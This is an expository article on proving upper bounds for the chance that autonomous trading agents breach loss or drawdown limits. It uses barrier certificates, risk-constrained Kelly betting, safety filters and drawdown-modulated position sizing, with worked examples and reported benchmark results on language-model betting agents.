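# Provable bounds on loss-limit breaches by autonomous financial trading agents

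## Loss limits, breach probabilities and certificates

A trading agent is software that chooses and places trades without a person approving each one. Its owner usually sets a loss limit, which is the most the account is allowed to lose, such as 10% of the opening balance. Many of these agents learn how to trade from data, and nobody can tell from inspecting the finished software what it will do on a day unlike those it trained on. It is still sometimes possible to prove an upper bound on the chance that such an agent will exceed its limit, but every bound depends on assumptions about the market and is only as reliable as they are. Most of the tools come from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines, where a similar problem is keeping a robot with a learned controller out of places it must not enter.

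An agent's policy is the rule, often a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into positions. In model-free reinforcement learning, software learns a policy by trial and error, without a model of its surroundings. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), which uses "policy" in the same sense for machines in general, lists this method's guarantees as "none intrinsic".

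Exposure is the money value of the position an agent holds in risky assets, and leverage is exposure divided by account value. In *On Control of Drawdown*, Hsieh (2026) defines account value recursively as the previous value plus exposure times the asset's return, minus trading costs. With 100 in the account and an exposure of 300, leverage is three, and a 4% fall in the asset reduces the account by 12%, which is enough to break a 10% loss limit in one step.

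### Loss from start and drawdown

A "10% limit" can apply to either loss from start or drawdown. Loss from start is the fall in account value below its initial value, as a percentage of the initial value. Drawdown is the fall below the highest value so far, as a percentage of that peak. If an account holds a single share, bought at 100, and the price goes to 125, 110 and then 95, the account ends with a loss from start of 5% and a drawdown of 24%, so it breaches the limit only if the limit applies to drawdown.

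| Day | Account value | Peak so far | Loss from start | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 125 | 125 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 110 | 125 | 0% | 12% |
| 3 | 95 | 125 | 5% | 24% |

If the limit applies to loss from the start, the account stays within it on all four days. If it applies to drawdown, the account breaches it on day 2, while the owner is still 10 ahead. The floor, which is the lowest permitted account value, stays at 90 under the loss-from-start limit and rises to 112.5 under the drawdown limit. The cushion is the account value minus the floor, so on day 1 it is 35 under the first limit and 12.5 under the second.

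The peak is never below the starting value, so drawdown is never smaller than loss from start. A bound on the chance of a 10% drawdown therefore also bounds the chance of a 10% loss from start, but the reverse does not hold. Drawdown depends on the current account value and the running peak. Hsieh tracks both, and any proof about a drawdown limit must include them in the account's state.

### Breach probability and its horizon

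The breach probability is the probability that the account exceeds its loss limit at least once within a stated horizon. An account that exceeds the limit and recovers by the end of the horizon has still breached. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) defines the same quantity for machines, as the chance of leaving a safe set at some point within K steps. It counts exits only at the sampling times. Similarly, a breach probability computed from daily closes misses any breach that is recovered within the day.

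A breach probability means very little without a time horizon. Suppose an agent has a 0.01% chance of breaching its loss limit each day, whatever has happened before. The chance of a breach is then 2.5% over a trading year of 252 days and 22% over ten years. Cosner and colleagues give a harsher example, in which a machine receives a fresh normally distributed shock at every step and must stay within one standard deviation of zero. Even the best possible controller has at least a 30% chance of failing at each step, so it is certain to fail eventually. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, state more generally that if the shocks have no upper limit on their size, the system eventually leaves the safe set with probability one.

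Unlike a robot in the wind, a trading agent can escape random disturbances by closing its positions. In Hsieh's recursion, an account with zero exposure does not change in value, so an agent that cuts its positions as it nears the floor can have a breach probability below one even over an unlimited horizon, provided it can sell them.

A backtest, which runs a policy over past prices and records what the account would have done, does not establish the probability that the policy will breach its loss limit. If a policy has a 5% chance of a breach each year, independent of other years, it has a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of going ten years without one. Ten clean years are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true breach probability of up to 26% a year. A clean record is even weaker evidence when the policy was selected for it. If a developer tries a hundred policies that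 each have a 20% chance of a breach each year, about eleven will show ten clean years, and the developer will naturally pick one of those.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes future years follow the same distribution as past ones, and because past prices do not react to the agent's own orders. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, also judge purely data-driven validation insufficient for robots and vehicles, because even rare failures can be catastrophic. A bound has to come from an argument that covers paths not yet observed.

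### Supermartingales and barrier certificates

The argument starts from the supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value, given the past, is never above its present value. The standard example is a gambler's money in a casino, which may rise on any spin but does not rise on average.

By Ville's inequality, if such a quantity starts at M₀ and is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches a level λ is at most M₀/λ. If the process is stopped when it first reaches λ, its average still cannot exceed M₀. Runs that reach λ stop at a value of at least λ, and the others are never below zero, so the average is at least λ times the probability of reaching λ. That probability therefore cannot exceed M₀/λ. For example, a gambler who enters a fair game with one coin and cannot borrow has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever holding ten coins.

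A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a danger score to each state of the trading account. The state includes at least the account's value and, under a drawdown limit, its peak value. In the form that Cao and colleagues use, B must be nonnegative everywhere and at least 1 wherever the account is in breach. From any state within the limit, the expected value of B one step later must also be no higher than the current value of B.

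The bound on the breach probability then takes two steps. Freeze the account at the moment of its first breach, if there is one. Freezing does not alter whether a breach happens, and it means that nothing after the breach can affect the argument. Along the frozen path B is a nonnegative supermartingale: before the breach by the third condition, and afterwards because it no longer moves. Now apply Ville's inequality with λ = 1. A breach forces B up to 1 or more, and the probability that B ever gets there is at most its starting value. Hence

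P(breach at any time) ≤ B(x₀),

where x₀ is the state in which the account begins. The horizon here is unlimited, and the proof nowhere mentions how the policy works inside.

Suppose an agent starts with 100, must not touch its floor of 90, and stakes 1 on each of a series of independent bets that it wins with probability 0.55. Let B be 9/11 raised to the power of the cushion. B is 1 at the floor, where the cushion is zero, and its expected value after one more bet equals its current value, because 0.55 × 9/11 + 0.45 × 11/9 = 1. B is therefore a certificate. The starting cushion is 10, so B(x₀) is (9/11)¹⁰, and the agent has at most a 13.4% chance of ever touching its floor. If the bets are actually even, B rises by 2% per bet on average and is no longer a certificate, even though the account and the agent are the same. An agent that keeps betting then has a 100% probability of breaching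 its floor.

### When the expected value may rise a little

The third condition is often too restrictive in practice, as Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019) point out in *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions*. They cite a result that no supermartingale exists on a bounded region where the noise never dies away. An agent that pays trading costs without a reliable edge has the same problem, because its danger score gradually rises.

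The remedy is to let the expected value of B rise by up to a constant c per step and to give up the unlimited horizon. Over N steps the bound becomes

P(breach within N steps) ≤ B(x₀) + cN.

The proof, which Cosner and colleagues give in slightly different notation, adds an allowance for the remaining steps. Let M after k steps be B plus c(N − k). Each step raises B by at most c on average and reduces the allowance by c, so M is a supermartingale. It is nonnegative up to step N, starts at B(x₀) + cN, and is at least 1 at any breach. By Ville's inequality, the probability of a breach within N steps is therefore at most B(x₀) + cN. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) gives this result for all steps from 0 to N. Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2019), in *Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates*, extend it to systems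 in which a controller chooses an input at every step, and point out that setting c = 0 recovers the result for an unlimited horizon. Santoyo and colleagues give the continuous-time counterpart, which uses a rate of increase multiplied by elapsed time.

If B(x₀) = 0.02, c = 0.0001 and N = 252 trading days, the bound is 0.02 + 0.0252 = 0.0452, or about 4.5% for the year. More than half of that comes from the daily allowance c. The bound rises to 7.0% over two years and reaches 100% after 9,800 trading days (about 39 years), when it is no longer informative. If the expected daily rise is actually 0.001 rather than 0.0001, the one-year bound is 27%.

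These numbers are upper bounds on the breach probability, not estimates of it. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) proves that the certificate's bound is at least as high as the failure probability that an exact step-by-step computation would give, and the gap can be very large. The usual way to find a certificate is to fix a template, such as a polynomial of a given degree, and have a computer search for coefficients that meet the conditions. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, did this for a simple one-dimensional system. Their bound on that system's failure probability fell from 99.4% with a polynomial of degree three to 89.2% with degree six and 61.1% with degree ten.

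A poor bound may therefore result from a poor search for a certificate. Jagtap and colleagues note that a certificate need not exist for a given system, and that no algorithm is guaranteed to find one that does exist. Cosner and colleagues replace Ville's inequality with Freedman's, which often gives a tighter bound. Freedman's inequality requires known limits on the variance and on how far a single step can fall below its expected value. Heavy-tailed returns have no limit on that shortfall.

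### Three kinds of promise

Published guarantees for trading agents cover different things, and a reader who mistakes one kind for another can be wrong by a wide margin.

A worst-case guarantee, such as Hsieh's, rules out a breach for every return in a support set, the set of returns assumed to be possible in one period. If the cushion is 10 and the asset can lose at most 5% in a day, an exposure of up to 200 cannot cause a breach that day, ignoring costs. The guarantee requires no probabilities, and Hsieh does not assume that one day's return is independent of the last. But it depends on the assumed maximum loss. A 6% fall on an exposure of 200 would lose 12 and breach the limit.

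A horizon promise caps the breach probability over a stated period, as a barrier certificate does. It can hold even when rare large losses are possible, provided that the expected value of B accounts for them, but it requires knowing a lot about the distribution of returns.

A per-step guarantee caps the probability of failure at each step. Mestres and colleagues show that if the next step is safe with probability at least 1 − δ from every safe state, then H steps in a row are safe with probability at least (1 − δ)ᴴ. A filter that is "99% safe" each day guarantees only an 8% chance of completing a 252-day year without a breach. Limiting the breach probability to 5% over the year requires a δ of about 0.02%, or one day in 4,900. The calculation multiplies conditional probabilities, so the 1 − δ must hold whatever the market has just done. An average over calm and turbulent days is not enough,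 although the looser bound of Hδ on the breach probability still holds if δ caps each day's overall failure probability.

A worst-case guarantee rules out a breach only if returns stay inside its support set. If the chance of a return outside the set is at most 0.02% on any day, given the past, the same conversion gives a breach probability of up to 4.9% a year. For financial returns, it is difficult to know whether the daily chance is that small.

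### Control barrier functions and safety filters

A barrier certificate applies to only one policy in one market. Its third condition concerns the next state, which depends on the agent's action, so retraining the agent can invalidate the certificate. Engineers avoid this by restricting which actions the agent can take.

A control barrier function h measures distance from the loss limit. It is zero or more while the account is within the limit and negative in breach, so higher values are safer, the opposite of the danger score B. In the discrete-time form that Cosner and colleagues use, an action is admissible if h after the step is at least α times h before it, for a fixed α between 0 and 1. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that this approach replaces a condition on whole trajectories, which nobody can check one by one, with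 a condition on single states.

If h is the cushion between the account's value and its floor, an account of 100 with a fixed floor of 90 has a cushion of 10. With α = 0.8, the cushion must still be at least 8 after the next day, so the agent may risk 2. If the asset can lose at most 5% in a day, the agent may hold an exposure of up to 40. After a 5% loss at that exposure, the cushion is 8 and the permitted exposure falls to 32. As long as the asset never loses more than 5% in a day, the account can approach its floor ever more slowly but never cross it.

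A safety filter enforces such a condition on an agent that does not take it into account, by changing each proposed trade as little as possible. In this example, the filter would allow a proposed exposure of 30 but reduce one of 150 to 40. Wang and colleagues divide a filter into a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, a monitor that checks each proposed action, and a scheme for intervening. Some filters hand control to the fallback only when the system reaches the edge of the safe set, which can cause erratic switching between the agent and the fallback. Filters built on control barrier functions solve a small optimisation problem at each step to find the admissible action nearest to the proposed one.

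The filter gives a worst-case guarantee if it ensures the condition for every return in a support set, but the guarantee is much weaker if the condition holds only on average. For example, the cushion of a 10% drawdown limit, measured as a share of the peak, starts at its maximum of 10%. If its expected value shrinks by no more than 0.5% a day, the bound that Cosner and colleagues derive from Ville's inequality puts the breach probability over 252 days at no more than 72%.

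A filter's proof doesn't refer to the policy it wraps, so the filter can wrap a policy that nobody understands. The monitor needs the current state and the proposed action, and the guarantee covers every sequence of admissible actions, whether a neural network, a person or a coin toss proposed them. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, a 2025 paper on robot manipulation, describes safety filters as able, in theory, to correct any policy. In its experiment, a filter that intervened only at the boundary stopped a robot arm from spilling a bag's contents, but also stopped it from lifting the bag. Similarly, a trading filter that kept the account in cash would prevent trading losses but also stop the agent from trading.

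With a filter, the guarantee relies on the model of the market instead of the agent's policy. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world, lists three conditions for an independent checker to be effective: its constraints are valid, it acts in time, and it does not fail for the same reasons as the policy it checks. A trading filter that takes its worst-case return from the same volatility estimate as the agent fails the third condition, since an error in that estimate affects both. Acting in time is even harder, because the agent's fallback is to sell, which requires a buyer, whereas a robot can often brake on its own. In a gap, when the price jumps without any trade at the levels in between, the filter cannot act, so the loss depends on the exposure it allowed beforehand.

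## Repeated bets with a capped probability of loss

A barrier certificate is easiest to find for a gambler who repeatedly faces the same bet at known odds, because the expected danger score after one more bet is then a short sum. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (Busseti, Ryu and Boyd, 2016) gives a method for choosing stakes that grow wealth as fast as possible while capping the probability that it ever falls below a given fraction of its starting value. The method also covers portfolios of many assets, but it needs the probabilities of the possible returns, which a trader, unlike a gambler playing dice, has to estimate.

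### Kelly betting

In 1956 John Kelly proposed staking a fixed fraction of current wealth on every bet, chosen to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. The logarithm matters because each bet multiplies wealth by some factor, so the logarithms of those factors add up. Over many bets, their average approaches its expected value, which is the long-run growth rate.

An even-money bet either doubles the stake or loses it. A gambler who wins such bets with probability 0.55 maximises expected wealth by staking everything each time. Expected wealth then rises by 10% per bet, but the first loss leaves the gambler with nothing. Hsieh and Barmish (2017) note in *On Kelly Betting* that the Kelly stake is a fraction 2p − 1 of wealth when the winning probability is p, which is 10% here. With this stake, the logarithm of wealth grows by 0.0050 per bet on average, so typical wealth doubles in about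 138 bets. The ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to that of a gambler who stakes any other fixed fraction tends to infinity with probability one.

With several bets or assets, let b list the fraction of wealth placed in each, with cash as the last entry. Let r list the amount each pays back per unit of money placed in it. Each period multiplies wealth by rᵀb, the sum of each fraction times its return. Busseti and colleagues assume that the fractions are never negative and add up to one, which excludes borrowing and short selling, and that returns in different periods are independent and follow the same distribution. A Kelly bettor chooses b to maximise E[log rᵀb].

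### The power certificate

A cautious gambler would add a second requirement, that the probability of wealth ever falling below a fraction α of its starting value must be less than β. This makes the problem hard, because in general no formula gives that probability in terms of b. Busseti and colleagues replace the requirement with a condition on a single period:

E[(rᵀb)^(−λ)] ≤ 1, where λ = log β / log α.

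They prove that if b meets this condition, the probability of ever falling below α is less than α^λ, which equals β.

The negative power weighs losses more heavily than gains. With λ = 10, a 10% loss contributes 2.87 to the average and a 10% gain contributes 0.39. A bet that moves wealth by 10% either way therefore passes only if a win is at least about three times as likely as a loss.

The bound follows from a barrier certificate. With wealth w measured in units of its starting value, the danger score is B(w) = (α/w)^λ. The score is never negative and is at least 1 whenever wealth is at or below α. Each period multiplies w by rᵀb, so it multiplies B by (rᵀb)^(−λ), and the condition keeps the expected value of that factor at or below 1. The expected value of B therefore never rises, and by Ville's inequality its starting value, α^λ, bounds the probability that wealth ever falls to α or below.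 Busseti and colleagues derive the same bound by reweighting the probabilities of the outcomes instead. The earlier score, 9/11 raised to the power of the cushion, is the same kind of certificate for a gambler whose bets add or subtract a fixed amount rather than multiply wealth.

The supermartingale argument works under weaker assumptions than Busseti and colleagues make. Returns may depend on the past, and the bettor may change b from one period to the next, as long as the condition holds in every period given everything that has happened so far. A safety filter could therefore enforce the condition on stakes that a neural network proposes, if the filter had the right probabilities for the next return.

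Such a filter is practical because the condition is convex, so any mixture of two acceptable lists of stakes is also acceptable. For any given return, rᵀb is linear in b, so its negative power is convex in b, and an average of convex functions is convex. Expected log growth is concave, so any local maximum over the acceptable stakes is also the global maximum. With finitely many outcomes, the problem takes a few lines of code in a standard solver. For other distributions, Busseti and colleagues use a slower method that needs only random samples of returns.

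A single value of λ limits the probability of losses of every size. For a 10% cap on the chance of ever losing 30%, λ is 6.46, and the same stakes keep the chance of ever losing half below about 1.1%. The Kelly stakes always meet the condition with λ = 1, which follows from the equations that define them. This guarantees only that a Kelly bettor's chance of ever falling below half the starting wealth is less than 50%.

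Busseti and colleagues bound the loss from initial wealth, although they call it "drawdown". Their bound relies on the ban on borrowing, because a bettor who keeps some cash can never reach zero, while leverage can make the expected value in the condition infinite.

### How tight the bound is

Busseti and colleagues tested the method on 20 assets, one of them cash, with 100 possible outcomes per period and randomly drawn outcome probabilities. Most returns multiplied the money in an asset by between 0.7 and 1.3, but they set 30 randomly chosen returns to 0.2 and another 30 to 2, so about 45% of outcomes contained at least one of these extreme returns. For each set of stakes, they simulated 10,000 runs of 100 periods and counted the runs in which wealth fell below 70% of its starting value.

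Kelly stakes breached the loss limit in 39.7% of simulated runs. Capping the probability of a breach at 10% reduced this to 7.3%, but growth in log wealth fell from 0.062 to 0.043 per period. Busseti and colleagues then lowered λ to 5.5, which loosened the bound to 14.1%. Breaches rose to 9.9% of runs and growth to 0.047. The usual alternative is fractional Kelly, which scales all the risky Kelly stakes down by the same factor. At the same simulated risk of about 10%, it grew by only about 0.035 per period because it cannot shift money between assets. In a second experiment, with continuously distributed returns, fractional Kelly did essentially as well as the constrained stakes.

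The bound exceeds the simulated frequency partly because it covers an unlimited horizon, while the runs stop after 100 periods. It is also calculated as if every breach left wealth exactly at the limit, but a losing bet usually takes wealth past it.

In these games, growth of 0.043 per period multiplies typical wealth 74-fold in 100 periods, far more than any trader can expect from 100 days in a market. The solver also used the same distribution that generated the runs. The experiments therefore show that the bound is fairly tight when the model is right, but they don't test what happens when the model is wrong.

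### A stake for the 0.55 bet

Suppose the owner of a betting agent accepts at most a 10% chance of ever losing 20% of the starting wealth, and the agent faces the even-money bet with a winning probability of 0.55. Then α = 0.8, β = 0.1 and λ = log 0.1 / log 0.8 = 10.32. The stake f, as a fraction of wealth, must satisfy

0.55 (1 + f)^(−10.32) + 0.45 (1 − f)^(−10.32) ≤ 1.

The largest such f is 1.77%, for which the two terms are 0.459 and 0.541. The agent's maximum stake is therefore less than a fifth of the Kelly amount. At this maximum, log wealth grows by 0.0016 per bet instead of 0.0050, so typical wealth takes about 430 bets to double instead of 138.

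In this case the true breach probability is between 7.4% and the bound of 10%. Once the agent has lost 13 more bets than it has won, it must be in breach, and the probability that this ever happens is (9/11)¹³, or 7.4%. At the full Kelly stake, three more losses than wins are enough to cause a breach, so the probability is between 55% and the bound of 80%.

### When the agent overestimates its edge

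The stake of 1.77% is only right if the winning probability really is 0.55. Call the expected profit per unit staked the edge, which is 2p − 1 for an even-money bet. For small stakes, the quadratic approximation that Busseti and colleagues give for their condition reduces to

λ + 1 ≈ 2 × edge / stake.

If the agent keeps the same stake and the true edge is smaller than it thinks, λ shrinks almost in proportion to the edge, and the upper bound, 0.8^λ, rises quickly. The table shows λ for a stake of 1.77% at each true winning probability, and the resulting upper bound on the probability of ever losing 20%. The lower bound is the probability that losses ever outnumber wins by 13.

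| True winning probability | λ achieved | Upper bound on breach | Lower bound on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10.32 | 10% | 7.4% |
| 0.54 | 8.05 | 17% | 12% |
| 0.53 | 5.78 | 28% | 21% |
| 0.52 | 3.52 | 46% | 35% |
| 0.51 | 1.26 | 76% | 59% |
| 0.50 | none | 100% | 100% |

If the true winning probability is 0.52 rather than the assumed 0.55, the bound rises from 10% to 46%, and the true probability of a breach rises to at least 35%. The agent would be slow to discover this error, because telling 0.52 from 0.55 takes about a thousand bets. A breach is eventually certain at any winning probability up to 0.5044, even though bets above 0.50 are profitable on average. A loss of 1.77% takes more off the logarithm of wealth than a gain of 1.77% adds, and below 0.5044 the edge is too small to make up the difference.

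Errors of this kind are common among AI agents. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading language models of early 2026 on betting through a simulated season of English Premier League football. The models had decades of match data and bookmakers' odds, could write and run their own prediction software, and were told to maximise long-run growth. Each played the season five times. All five lost money on average, from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5. Three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything.

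Most of the models had tested their strategies on past seasons first, and often found a profit. Grady and colleagues identify inaccurate predictions as the main cause of the losses, which poor staking then made worse. They give a formula that explains why. If a Kelly bettor's beliefs are p, the odds imply probabilities q, and the true probabilities are p*, then at odds with no bookmaker's margin

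expected log growth = D(p*‖q) − D(p*‖p),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a set of probabilities is from the truth. The bettor's wealth grows only if its beliefs are closer to the truth than the odds are. On the bets they chose to place, all five models had predictions further from the results than the market's. The real odds also included a margin of about 5.3%, which an agent must overcome before it has any edge at all.

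A correct staking formula would not have prevented these agents' losses, because it takes their estimated probabilities as input. In seven runs, the agent wrote code for Kelly stakes but never called it when betting. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for a quarter of the Kelly stake, then accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a single match. GPT-5.4 responded most sensibly in one run, where it concluded that it had no edge and placed penny bets for the rest of the season. Busseti and colleagues prove that the best stake under their condition is zero when no bet has a positive expected profit.

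The risk condition also doesn't remove bets that rest on a bad estimate. Long (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly for Mutually Exclusive Outcomes*, studies events such as horse races, where exactly one outcome occurs and the bookmaker's prices for all outcomes add up to more than one. An ordinary Kelly bettor ranks the outcomes by estimated probability divided by price and backs those above a threshold. Long proves, under a mild assumption that makes the threshold unique, that a bettor who adds the risk condition backs exactly the same outcomes with different stakes. An agent that backs a horse only because it overestimates the horse's chances will therefore still back it under the risk condition, but with a different stake.

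One remedy is to move the estimates towards the market's. Grady and colleagues report that Bill Benter, who built a computer system for betting on Hong Kong horse races, combined his model's probabilities with those implied by the public odds. He also staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount to allow for errors in his estimates.

Another approach is to choose stakes that work for every distribution in a plausible range. In *Distributional Robust Kelly Gambling*, Sun and Boyd (2018) maximise the lowest growth rate over such a range. In their example with 20 horses, each outcome's probability can differ from its estimate by up to 26% of that estimate. Ordinary Kelly stakes grow wealth by 4.3% per race if the estimates are right, but lose 2.2% per race in the worst case. A bettor with a negative growth rate eventually breaches every loss limit. The robust stakes grow wealth by 2.2% per race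 if the estimates are right and by 0.7% in the worst case.

Sun and Boyd optimise growth, but a range of distributions can be applied equally well to the risk condition. The bettor requires E[(rᵀb)^(−λ)] ≤ 1 under every distribution in the range, and the problem stays convex because the intersection of convex sets is convex. For the even-money bet, keeping the 10% cap at every winning probability from 0.52 upwards cuts the stake from 1.77% to 0.71%. If the true probability is 0.55, the smaller stake reduces growth from 0.0016 to 0.0007 per bet. It guarantees the 10% cap only if the true probability is at least 0.52.

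*Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) describes the loss of performance from estimation errors as an open problem. It proves that adding an option, a contract whose payoff depends on the asset's price, can make Kelly investing robust to these errors in the long term. The proof assumes the price can move to only two values in each period, which is much simpler than any real market.

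### Drawdown from the peak

The power certificate gives no lasting protection against drawdown, even when the probabilities are exact. The wealth of a bettor with an edge tends to grow, so the risk of a given loss from starting wealth falls mostly in the first few hundred bets. Drawdown is measured from the peak, which rises with wealth, so the bettor faces the same risk of drawdown again after each new peak.

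Anyone who keeps staking the same fraction of wealth on independent bets that can lose will, with probability one, eventually suffer every drawdown short of 100%. Suppose each bet has a probability of at least δ of losing at least a share ε of wealth. For any drawdown d below 100%, some number n of such losses in a row reduces wealth by at least d. If the bets are divided into successive blocks of n, each block independently has a probability of at least δⁿ of consisting entirely of such losses. The probability that none of the first m blocks does so is therefore at most (1 − δⁿ)^m, which tends to zero as m grows. Wealth at the start of a losing block is no higher than its previous peak, so the drawdown at the end of the block is at least d. This holds for any edge and any positive stake.

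At a stake of 1.77% on the 0.55 bet, 13 straight losses cost the agent 20.7% of its capital. The chance of losing any given 13 bets in a row is only 1 in 32,000, but a 20% drawdown can also build up with wins in between. On average, the agent first falls 20% below its peak after about 560 bets, or a little over two years at one bet per trading day. However, the probability that it ever falls 20% below its starting capital is at most 10%.

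Hsieh and Barmish give a more extreme case, an even-money bet with a 0.99 probability of winning. The Kelly stake is 98% of wealth, so a single loss causes a 98% drawdown, and the chance of at least one loss in 252 bets is 92%. But the chance of ever falling below half the starting wealth is only about 5%, because five wins increase wealth 30-fold, and a loss on the next bet still leaves 61% of the starting amount.

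The expected maximum drawdown can still grow without limit over time when prices move without jumps. Malekpour and Barmish (2013), in *A Drawdown Formula for Stock Trading Via Linear Feedback*, analyse a trader who continuously keeps exposure at a fixed multiple of wealth, with no trading costs, in a market where prices follow geometric Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random growth. They measure drawdown as the fall in the logarithm of wealth from its peak. Its expected maximum grows roughly with the logarithm of time when exposure is below twice the Kelly level, with the square root of time at exactly twice, and in proportion to time above that. In one of their examples, a fully invested trader holds a stock with an expected return of 25% a year and a volatility of 71%, which is twice the Kelly exposure. By their formula, the expected maximum drawdown over five years is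 no more than 86%, and their simulations came within a few percentage points of the formula.

Betting a fixed fraction of wealth can still meet a cap on drawdown over a limited number of bets, if the fraction is small enough. Finding the best fractions for several simultaneous bets is harder under a drawdown cap than under a cap on loss from starting wealth. Hsieh and Barmish conjectured from simulations with two coins that the acceptable fractions form a convex set, but they proved convexity only for a substitute condition on the expected logarithm of the worst drawdown. No fixed fraction meets the cap over an unlimited number of bets, so an agent with a permanent drawdown limit has to vary the fraction it bets.

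## A position-sizing rule that never breaches its drawdown limit if returns are bounded

The simplest way for an agent to keep to a permanent drawdown limit is to cap its exposure at a fixed multiple of the cushion. In *On Drawdown-Modulated Feedback Control in Stock Trading*, Hsieh and Barmish (2017) proved that such a rule, which they call drawdown modulation, never breaches the limit if every return lies between two known bounds. This worst-case guarantee holds however the agent picks its trades within the cap.

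### Exposure in proportion to the cushion

If V is the account value, d the current drawdown and D the limit, the largest long exposure the rule permits is

(D − d) / (1 − d) × V / |worst return|.

The peak equals V / (1 − d), so the part before the last division sign equals (D − d) times the peak, which is the cushion. The agent may therefore hold enough of the asset that the worst possible period would cause a loss equal to the cushion, but no more.

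Suppose an account has peaked at 100 and now stands at 95, its drawdown limit is 10%, and the asset's worst possible daily return is −20%. The floor is 90 and the cushion is 5, so the agent may hold up to 25 of the asset. A 20% fall would then cost it 5 and leave the account at 90, on the limit. A 30% fall, which the assumption rules out, would cost 7.5 and leave 87.5, a drawdown of 12.5%. A short position loses money when the price rises, so its maximum size depends on the asset's largest possible daily gain. If that gain is 25%, the agent may short up to 20.

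The table follows an agent that starts at 100 and always holds the largest permitted long exposure.

| Day | Asset return | Account value | Cushion | Exposure for the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| 1 | −10% | 95 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | −10% | 92.50 | 2.50 | 12.50 |
| 3 | +10% | 93.75 | 3.75 | 18.75 |
| 4 | +10% | 95.63 | 5.63 | 28.13 |

The asset ends 2% below its starting price and the account 4.4% below its starting value. An agent that bought 50 worth of the asset and kept it would have lost only 1%. The rule makes the agent sell after falls and buy after rises, so it loses money whenever the price swings down and back.

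Hsieh and Barmish do not assume that returns are independent, but they assume no trading costs, no interest and the ability to trade any amount at the current price. The bounds on returns must also cover the whole time between one chance to trade and the next. For an agent that trades at each day's close, that includes weekends and any trading halt.

Hsieh and Barmish tested the rule on Tesla shares with a 5% drawdown limit. The worst of the 60 daily returns up to 28 March 2014 was −4.9%, which would allow an exposure of about 20 times the cushion. They ruled out borrowing and chose the multiple with the highest expected log growth, 11.15. At that multiple, only a one-day fall of more than 9.0% can break the limit, well above the worst fall in the sample. Over the next 60 trading days, the account gained 0.5% with a maximum drawdown of about 5%, while the Kelly strategy gained 13.6% with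 a drawdown of 22.5%.

### Restarting after the cushion has gone

The Tesla account earned so little partly because it used up its allowed drawdown. Hsieh and Barmish point out that exposure drops to zero once drawdown reaches the limit, as if the agent had placed a stop-loss order. In the earlier example, trading stops when the account falls to 90. The account then holds only cash and cannot recover, so the agent never trades again.

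An account just above the floor is not much better off. At 90.10, the cushion is 0.10 and the agent may hold 0.50 in the asset. If the asset then rose by 1% every day, the cushion would grow by 5% a day. The account would need 95 such days to return to its peak, by which time the asset would have more than doubled.

*On Data-Driven Drawdown Control with Restart Mechanism in Trading* (Hsieh, 2023) lets the agent restart when drawdown exceeds 90% of its limit, or 9% for a 10% limit. The agent treats the current value as a new peak, which resets its measured drawdown to zero, and trades in smaller sizes from then on.

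Hsieh tested this on a fund that tracks world stock markets, from January 2020 to September 2022, with a 10% drawdown limit. Without restarts, the account lost 8.4% because it used up its cushion in the crash of early 2020 and missed the recovery. With restarts, it gained 21.0%. Buying and holding the fund gained 10.6%, with a drawdown of 34.2%.

Restarting replaces the original limit with a much weaker one. If the agent restarts at 91, its floor moves from 90 to 81.9. After four such restarts the floor is 61.7, so an owner who asked for a maximum drawdown of 10% could lose 38%. The rule still limits the fall from the highest value since the latest restart, but it doesn't limit the number of restarts, so smaller positions slow the losses but don't cap the total.

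In a second test, on Bitcoin with a 20% drawdown limit, the account with restarts gained 101.8% and had a maximum drawdown of 20.18%, a small breach that the rule was supposed to prevent. The account without restarts gained 17.4%, with a maximum drawdown of 20.00%. Both started with an exposure of about 2.6 times the cushion. At that exposure, only a one-day fall of more than 39% can breach the limit, so the restarts probably caused the breach.

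An owner could keep a firm overall limit by fixing the number of restarts in advance. With one restart under a 10% rule, the account cannot fall more than 19% below its original peak. *On the optimal design of a new class of proportional portfolio insurance strategies in a jump-diffusion framework* (2024) proposes a related change for funds that guarantee a minimum value at a set date. Its modified rule keeps such a fund in the market even after a jump has taken it below its floor, which can reduce the final loss.

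### The exact condition for a safe trade

In September 2026 Hsieh extended drawdown modulation to trading costs and to any bounded support set. The central theorem concerns an account that is currently within its drawdown limit. A trade keeps it within the limit for every return in the support set if and only if

worst-case loss + costs ≤ cushion.

The floor moves when the account reaches a new peak, so the proof needs two cases. If the trade takes the account above its old peak, the new drawdown is zero and the limit holds. Otherwise the peak and the floor stay where they were, and the limit holds exactly when the loss, including costs, is no larger than the cushion. The agent therefore only has to check whether its largest possible loss exceeds the current cushion. If it doesn't, no return in the support set can cause a breach. If it does, at least one return can, so the trade is unsafe.

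An account starts with a drawdown of zero, so if every trade meets the condition, the account stays within its limit on every day of the horizon. The condition is also necessary, so a safety filter with a looser condition lets through trades that could cause a breach. A filter with a stricter condition blocks some safe trades.

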